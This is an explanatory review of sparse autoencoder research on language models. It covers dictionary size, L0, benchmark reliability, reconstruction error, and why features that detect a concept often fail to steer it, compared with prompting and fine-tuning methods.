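A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no single size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off within one dictionary, because their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues got a better balance by giving each nested dictionary about 75% as much weight in the loss as the next larger one. The resulting SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but still showed some hedging and absorption.

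### The wrong L0

Setting L0 too low has much the same effect as making the dictionary too small. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five underlying features, two of them active on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the directions it learned for the other four each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct answer.

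Their larger example had 50 underlying features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error at that sparsity would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Training at an L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many correct, whereas the low setting affected every one.

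Language models have no known true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which increases when many features contain the same ingredients. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also identified concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

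The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. It is more reliable for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best value.

A low L0 could be one reason feature steering often disappoints. If each feature is a blend, amplifying one pushes the model towards many concepts at once, including combinations that never occur in text, such as a single token that means dog, cat, bird and fish. It may also push the model away from unrelated concepts, and the negative of a concept's direction may not mean anything. This explanation is plausible, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test it by steering. One test would be to train SAEs for the same layer at L0s of 50 and 200, then steer with matching features from each.

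### Scoring an SAE on a real model

Without known features, researchers judge SAEs by what they can do with them. SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, has eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to tell which texts activate it |
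| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of features, or just one, can identify a concept such as sentiment |
| Absorption | How often first-letter features miss words they should fire on |
| Unlearning | Whether clamping features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating gender features helps a profession classifier that had come to rely on gender |
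| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts unharmed |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a subject and leave its other facts alone |

Good reconstruction doesn't reliably predict good results on the other tests, as the Matryoshka SAEs showed. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an infinitely large SAE could give every activation its own feature. It would explain nothing, despite having perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1.

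RAVEL comes closest of the eight to testing precise steering. For example, the aim might be to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The experimenters run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a mask that selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result and put it back into the model. The cause score measures how often the country changes, and the isolation score measures how often the language and other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

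An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it has perfect isolation but no effect. RAVEL's mask can select many features, using training examples to find them. A high score therefore shows that some group of features supports a precise edit, which is a weaker result than finding one labelled feature that does.

The best L0 also depends on the test. SAEs scored best on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation with an L0 above 400, but Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They suspect that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active feature, which would also be expected if most SAEs have too low an L0.

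### Dictionaries with random directions

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad dictionary would get. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs that could learn only some of their parts:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder again trains as usual.
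- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. In interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. These were the average results on the other measures:

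| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder scores close to the trained SAE in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), while the frozen decoder scores close to it in sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72).

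The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, and a 37-degree turn can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a tighter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.3, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

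The frozen decoder's directions are random, and its causal editing score is 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. This seems the more relevant comparison for steering, and it suggests that precise edits require directions that are at least partly learned.

### Weak tests or meaningless features?

The frozen baselines show that good scores aren't proof that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but the features of trained SAEs may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

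One reason to prefer the narrower conclusion is that the tests leave little room for dictionaries to score differently. Guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing, and Karvonen and colleagues found that raw coordinates of the residual stream, with no SAE, score 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. A gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a frozen one is therefore a larger share of the usable range than it seems. Also, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any given concept by chance.

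RAVEL hardly works in some settings. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Similar scores in these settings mainly mean that none of the SAEs supported good edits.

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, with three seeds per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing.

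Retraining results are separate evidence that ordinary SAEs learn more than soft-frozen ones can. Two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds start from directions that are almost at right angles. If a feature in each turns as far as it can towards the same concept, their cosine similarity is still only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Yet about half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs reappeared above that threshold in nearly every run. Those directions must come largely from the data, although this doesn't prove that the model uses them as separate variables.

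Korznikov and colleagues tested small groups of SAE features and found that when a probe could use five features, the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. They also argue that defending SAEs on the grounds that groups of features capture a concept together, even if no single one does, would give up the main use of SAEs, because people label and steer features one at a time.

A comparison with bad dictionaries also needs a correct one, to show how high a correct dictionary would score. Nobody can build one for Gemma, but it is possible for artificial data whose features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a perfect SAE made from such features as a reference, alongside SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions.

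The interpretability result is probably the most troubling one for steering, because label scores test only a feature's encoder. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so a feature can fire on a clear concept while its decoder points in a mostly random direction. A good label score is therefore no evidence that adding the feature's direction will produce the concept.

### The part of the activation with no feature

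An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still leave a large reconstruction error e, the part of an activation that it misses. The trained SAE above explains 85% of the variance, but its error is typically about 39% as long as the activation, when both are measured from their averages.

Much of an SAE's reconstruction error is predictable from the activation, so it may matter more for steering than noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found that the best linear function of the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

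A missing direction would produce this kind of error. If the model uses a direction u that the SAE ignores, the error contains (x·u)u, which is a linear function of x. The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which is consistent with larger SAEs picking up some of the missing features. The stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues also suggested this.

By contrast, the rest of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the dictionary grew, provided L0 stayed the same. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary will never remove this part of the error. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary may help least on the texts where the current one is worst.

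Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each of the two parts to see what they contain. The new SAEs explained about 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. The linear part therefore seems to contain more features that the original SAE could have learned, but the difference is modest.

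The model uses both parts of the error. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting text. When Engels and colleagues added either part back, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A better encoder recovers only a little of what is missing. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed and used a search algorithm to choose which features to activate on each token. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Better reconstruction also may not mean better features. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with a more elaborate encoder, matching pursuit, reconstructed activations better without learning the underlying features.

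Some features may stay in the reconstruction error however long training lasts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that allows this, which is that the missing feature varies widely while the features already in the dictionary are inactive. Roughly speaking, an existing feature could represent the missing content only by firing on many more tokens, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

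Feature steering cannot target a concept in the error e, because clamping changes one feature and leaves e unchanged. If the concept's direction u lies in e and no decoder direction is close to u, changing a single feature has little effect on the concept. Even ablating every feature in the dictionary would leave the concept in place. Leaving out e would remove it, along with everything else in the error, including content the model needs for its predictions.

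In principle, a weighted sum of several features could still produce u, because an SAE has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. But the dictionary doesn't specify which weights to use. To choose them, someone would first have to find u another way, such as by comparing activations on texts with and without the concept, and could then add u to the model directly.

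## Does a feature that detects a concept also produce it?

A feature that detects a concept often doesn't produce it. The feature can fire on most texts about the concept and almost nothing else, and amplifying it can still leave the model's output unchanged.

An SAE's encoder detects a concept, but steering uses the decoder direction, whose effect depends on how later layers use it. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of unlabeled linear probes. A probe can detect a variable accurately even if the model never uses that variable to generate text.

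### A good detector with no control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented places. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on its activations perfectly distinguished real places from invented ones. One SAE feature at layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones.

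That feature separated the two sets of questions perfectly, but it did not work as a control for making the model admit ignorance. When the researchers amplified it by up to 50 times, the model refused no more often than before and lost two correct answers about real things. They also tried adding the difference between the average activations on the two sets. This direction separated the sets perfectly too, but it made the model refuse less.

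Refusing seems to depend on a different direction. The researchers built a refusal direction from the output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot", and its cosine similarity with a detecting direction built in the same way was only 0.12. Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder set of invented questions. Khan and colleagues found features that raise the refusal rate in other models, but the feature for unfamiliar names does not control refusal in this one.

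A single direction can both detect and produce some behaviours. Gemma normally wraps JSON in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the markers every time.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not show in advance whether the detector would also control the output. They could find out only by intervening. Many directions can detect the same thing, and their two perfect detectors of invented names were almost at right angles to each other. Even for the JSON markers, a detector built from activations was nearly at right angles to the direction that worked for control.

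### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores use ℓ, the list of 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most. For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|.

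A high score means that the feature fires on the same words its direction points to.

The output score comes from a small intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10. They find the token from ℓ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score S_out is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is very close to 1 for any token with a real chance of appearing. In practice, the score is roughly the probability that the feature gives to its best token.

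Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference between detecting a concept and producing it. One, at layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. With the opening "She saw a", moderate steering has no relevant effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school". The other, at layer 22, is associated with "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it makes the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess, but at a higher strength the model just repeats "hair".

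The "primary" feature makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", for example with "school".

The two scores also vary with depth. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that features rarely scored high on both. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, perhaps because they serve intermediate steps that correspond to no particular word.

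A few hybrid features score high on both, but they tend to produce words associated with the concept rather than words for the concept itself. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

To test whether the output score is useful, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations per feature and counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Choosing later layers doesn't fully explain the gain, because filtering by output score within those layers still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

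The test is partly circular because the score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list. It shows that a feature that promotes its tokens after one prompt will usually promote them after others. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, provides better evidence. The same filter also raised scores there.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

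An SAE whose features have accurate labels steers only slightly better on average. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's labels with the interpretability test from SAEBench. They then steered with 100 features per SAE and scored the results with AxBench's method. A language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean,

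3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any rating is zero.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of any two of the SAEs picked at random is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and had disappeared by an L0 of 520. It was slightly negative for one of the five SAE designs.

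These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than its neighbours in the same dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook also found only a weak link for single features in their steering experiments.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features. Their measure, Delta Token Confidence, ignores labels and token lists and records only how much a feature changes the certainty of the next prediction. For a distribution p whose k largest probabilities are p₁ to p_k,

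C_k(p) = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ,

and the measure is C_k with the feature amplified minus C_k without. They use k = 1, so only the top token counts. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the measure is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. They select features with large changes in either direction.

| Model | Average steering score, all features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by Delta Token Confidence |
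|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table imply smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% is probably the mean of the percentage gains for individual SAEs. The method also tries several groups of high-ranking features for each SAE and keeps the group that steers best, which may inflate its results. Even the best average is low on a scale that runs to 2.

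After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. But this correlation uses the percentage gain from selection, whereas the first used the steering score itself. If selection doubled every SAE's score, the gain would be 100% everywhere and correlate with nothing, even though the more interpretable SAEs would still steer better. The result therefore shows only that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection.

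### Why activation data can't settle the question

Many selection methods, including those that Liu and colleagues extended, rank features by their activations alone. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically why these rankings can mislead.

Let H be the model's activations and F(H) an output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If an intervention adds Δ to the activations, its effect for small changes is

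α = E[Δ · ∇F(H)],

where the gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the activations. A discovery score depends only on the values of H and F that occurred on a set of texts. Two models could agree on all of those texts and still react differently to a push in a direction along which the texts never varied. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of output functions, the recorded data then fix neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

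In their experiments, over 99.9% of a typical steering push lay outside the variation in the recorded activations. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points can vary in at most ten dimensions, so larger samples would cover more of the push.

Their main theorem covers a common shortcut, which is to fit a regression of the output on a feature and treat the slope as a forecast of the effect of steering. If ρ is the forecast, the error is exactly

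ρ − α = s + c − e.

The term s arises when the output responds nonlinearly, so that the slope across texts differs from the model's average sensitivity at each text. The term c arises when something else varies with the feature in ordinary text but stays fixed during the intervention. The term e matters when the size of the change differs between prompts, as in ablation, and is zero when steering adds a fixed amount.

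A feature can detect a concept without producing it. In the simplest example, an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output equals the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone doesn't affect the output. Feature splitting and absorption can create this kind of overlap between features.

Guo and colleagues tested how large the errors are in practice on eleven short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers. In each usable task, they steered slightly in both directions along each of the ten features with the largest regression coefficients.

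| Model | Coefficient had the opposite sign to the steering effect | Typical ratio of coefficient to effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 130 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 270 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 300 |

The wrong signs are partly noise, because some groups contained only a few prompts. Even if the true coefficients equalled the steering effects, noise of this size would flip the sign in almost half of cases. A fairer test uses only the 80 cases where both the coefficient and the gradient-based effect differed significantly from zero. The signs disagreed in 22 of these, or about 28%. Noise can't explain the difference in size between the coefficients and the effects, which was significant in far more cases.

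Computing the gradient avoids most of these errors and takes one backward pass per prompt. For small pushes, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 380 cases and predicted its size almost exactly. It also predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

The gradient predicts the effects of steering less reliably when the push is large, as it usually is in practice. When the researchers added five times a feature's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for 39% to 60% of these features, depending on the model. The gradient is therefore a good way to shortlist features, but users still have to test them at the strength they intend to use.

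### Choosing features by detection alone

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the best feature for a concept among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. The 20 tasks covered concepts such as Portuguese text, tax filing and weather forecasts. An agent could write its own test sentences and see which features fired on them, but it had no tool for steering, so its search relied on activations. It then submitted one feature, which the researchers scored on texts the agent hadn't seen.

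The activation score is 100 if the feature ranks every text about the concept above every other text, and 0 if it does no better than chance. For the steering score, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the model's replies. The researchers subtracted the higher of two baseline ratings, one without steering and one with a random steering direction, and converted the result to a 100-point scale. They compared the agents with reference features taken from the public site Neuronpedia or chosen by people.

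| | Activation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.91 | 31.47 |

The agents' features detected concepts nearly as well as the reference features but steered the model only about half as much. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers set the steering strength for the agents' features to avoid broken text but kept a preset strength for the reference features. They also used the evaluation texts when choosing the reference features, which favours those features on detection.

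Some of the steering failures were failures of detection. On the Portuguese task, features from four agents did not change the language of the model's replies. The feature from Claude Opus 5 had fired more strongly on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation in the agent's own tests. The other three did not fire on some ordinary Portuguese sentences but did fire on an English warranty notice.

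A feature can steer strongly without firing strongly. One feature from GPT-5.6 Sol that steered into Portuguese separated the texts perfectly, but hundreds of other features fired more strongly on Portuguese text. Its steering score was 88.75, slightly above the reference feature's 85.

A strict detection standard can exclude a feature that steers better. In the real estate listings task, two agents rejected a broad feature because it also fired a little on other kinds of advertisement. Kimi K3 accepted it, and it steered more strongly than the more specific feature the other two chose, though it also produced more broken text.

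### Does selection solve the problem?

Arad and colleagues attribute poor steering results to researchers choosing the wrong features. The gains from both selection methods support this. If someone wants the model to talk about hair and can try several features, it makes sense to keep the one that works.

Selecting features by output score raises the average by removing weak features, without improving the ones that remain. Even a lenient threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. This is fine for a demonstration that can use any concept, but less helpful to someone who needs a particular one, because the only feature for it may be among those removed.

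The output score is also a small steering trial, with one prompt, one strength and one predicted token. It is a useful predictor of steering when the concept has characteristic words. Deception and uncertainty have no such words, so a feature could change how the model reasons without promoting any token in ℓ, and the filter would discard it. A feature could also pass the filter by promoting a word that often accompanies the behaviour, without producing the behaviour itself.

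*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a feature that makes a model stop and reconsider its reasoning. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just make the model more likely to write "Wait". Either kind of feature would pass a steering test that counts how often the model reconsiders. The difference would matter when the model should express doubt in another way, such as by asking the user a question.

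Tests of what a feature detects can expose some of these cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted the words that most activate supposed reasoning features into passages with no reasoning, to see whether the words alone would trigger the features. For features that the words did not trigger, they used a language model to look for non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. They found both, which suggests that these features track wording that tends to accompany reasoning.

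Lin and colleagues measure how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. They compute how sensitive its activation is to each earlier token, convert these sensitivities into shares p(t) that add up to 1, and take the entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

H is 0 if one token accounts for everything and 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally. Features that fire on particular words usually have lower H than features that depend on context.

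They applied this to 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Steering with all 25 raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 89%. But 21 of them fired almost exclusively on the first token of a prompt, regardless of the prompt's content. Steering with only those 21 raised the share to 91%, while steering with only the four that responded to content gave 50%. Steering in a random direction, with the same strength as the 21 features combined, gave 63%.

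So the features that produced the safe behaviour did not detect anything harmful. Someone who saw only the steering result would probably have labelled all 25 as features for harmful requests. A defence that depends on a position marker may still be useful, but its success is no reason to expect those features to recognise harm elsewhere.

Choosing features that depend on more context doesn't reliably improve steering either. Lin and colleagues clamped the fifth of features that depend most on context in a reasoning model, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1%. Clamping the bottom fifth raised accuracy to 90.3%, and clamping a random fifth raised it to 90.1%, so most of the gain had little to do with which features they chose. In two other models, clamping either the top or the bottom fifth made accuracy lower than it was without steering.

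Testing a feature at a single steering strength can also give the wrong impression of what it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3 1.7B that activates on texts containing disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature should have raised this rate, but at a moderate strength the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared.

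Many of the philosophical answers were only partly coherent, so some of this change may be damage. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where steering against a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with fluent text written as "we". A planned search through 50 features of the Qwen model found no more such clean switches, so they may be uncommon. However, when steering in that search was strong enough to change the model's style, the text was already breaking down, so the search could easily have missed some.

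For an abstract behaviour, the output score can't replace measuring the behaviour directly, on varied prompts and at several steering strengths. This takes much more work than one pass through the model per feature. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs to evaluate 100 features from a single SAE, testing each with ten instructions at six strengths.

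## How does feature steering compare with prompting and other methods?

A written instruction usually steers a language model better than an SAE feature does. Other methods of changing activations, especially those that learn from examples of the concept, also tend to beat single features. Choosing or labeling features more carefully leads to much higher scores, but prompting still does better on broad sets of concepts. In one narrow task, vectors that combine many features have beaten a prompt.

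### How AxBench scores a method

Much of the evidence comes from AxBench, which appeared in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each one into answers to unrelated requests. They steered at two layers of each model. For each concept and layer, the procedure had four steps:

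1. They drew ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of everyday requests.
2. The steered model answered each instruction at 14 different strengths, in up to 128 tokens.
3. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.
4. The strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions became the setting for the other five, and only those five counted.

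An answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give some examples. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma 2 9B correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned the user about drinking too much. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

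With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept rating was again 2, but the instruction rating was 0, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score 0.

The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer that receives three 1s. So if a method averages 0.165, at most 16.5% of its answers scored above zero.

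### The rival methods

For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which is placed before the user's request. Three other baselines use fine-tuning (further training). Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA trains a pair of small matrices for each weight matrix it changes and adds their product to the original matrix. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns an edit to the activations within a small subspace.

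Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 steer along a single direction, as an SAE feature does, but they learn it from examples of one concept. Difference-in-means subtracts one average activation from another:

w = mean(h on texts with the concept) − mean(h on texts without it)

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction to detect the concept and produce it. On token i it computes a detection value,

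aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w).

During training, it multiplies w by the average of the k largest detection values in the text and adds the result to every activation. One term of the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the example answers, and the other penalises detection values outside the top k. A direction that detects the concept but doesn't help the model write about it would have a high loss. To steer, both methods add α w, just as feature steering adds α dᵢ.

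Each concept had 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for less than $0.00006 each, so a full set costs under a cent.

The table gives the steering scores at each layer. AUROC measures detection. It is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average steering score | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | Detection (AUROC) |
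|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.942 |
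| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.940 |

At most 17% of the answers from SAE steering scored above zero, compared with at least 44% of the answers from prompting. With the larger model, the prompting score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the SAE score barely changed.

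The SAE trails difference-in-means by a smaller margin. The gap is clear at the earlier layer of each model but small at the later one. When the two methods were compared on each concept, difference-in-means won 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

On the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the version of Gemma without instruction tuning. This mismatch probably explains little, because SAE features did no better on the 9B model, which didn't have this problem.

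### Better detection, same steering

Since the other methods had examples to learn from, Wu and colleagues also used examples to choose SAE features. For each concept, they chose the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Galeone and colleagues had found the same pattern for invented place names, and this test extended it to 500 concepts.

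Methods other than SAEs can also detect concepts well but steer poorly. The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did but steered less than half as well. A probe can use anything that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, including directions that only cancel out irrelevant variation. Difference-in-means measures how the average activations differ between the two sets of texts, which is probably closer to what the model needs to write about the concept.

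A more serious complication is that the SAE's labels may be wrong. AxBench takes all 500 concepts from the SAE's own dictionary, which favours SAEs in one respect, because every concept has a feature labelled with it. But if the label is wrong, a prompt will still follow it and score well, while the feature gets a zero for producing something else. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor results partly to the automatic labels, which they say lean towards particular words and miss abstract ideas. An SAE's AxBench score therefore doesn't distinguish features that can't steer from features that steer towards something other than their labels.

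### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench on both of the benchmark's Gemma 2 9B layers. They kept only the features with a high enough output score, which measures how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens associated with it.

| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the original AxBench run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
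| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAE features scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) but somewhat lower at layer 20 (0.546 against 0.630). Arad and colleagues put the layer 20 score at 90.7% of the best method's, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. The SAE score is 87% of ReFT-r1's.

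The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. Before Arad and colleagues filtered out any features, their scores were already well above those in AxBench for the same concepts and features. At layer 31, this unexplained difference made up three-quarters of the total rise. They suggest that it may come from the instructions, because Wu and colleagues did not release the ones they sampled, or from an unstable judge. The two teams also scaled their steering differently, which could matter just as much. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, which is less than the two- to threefold improvement they report.

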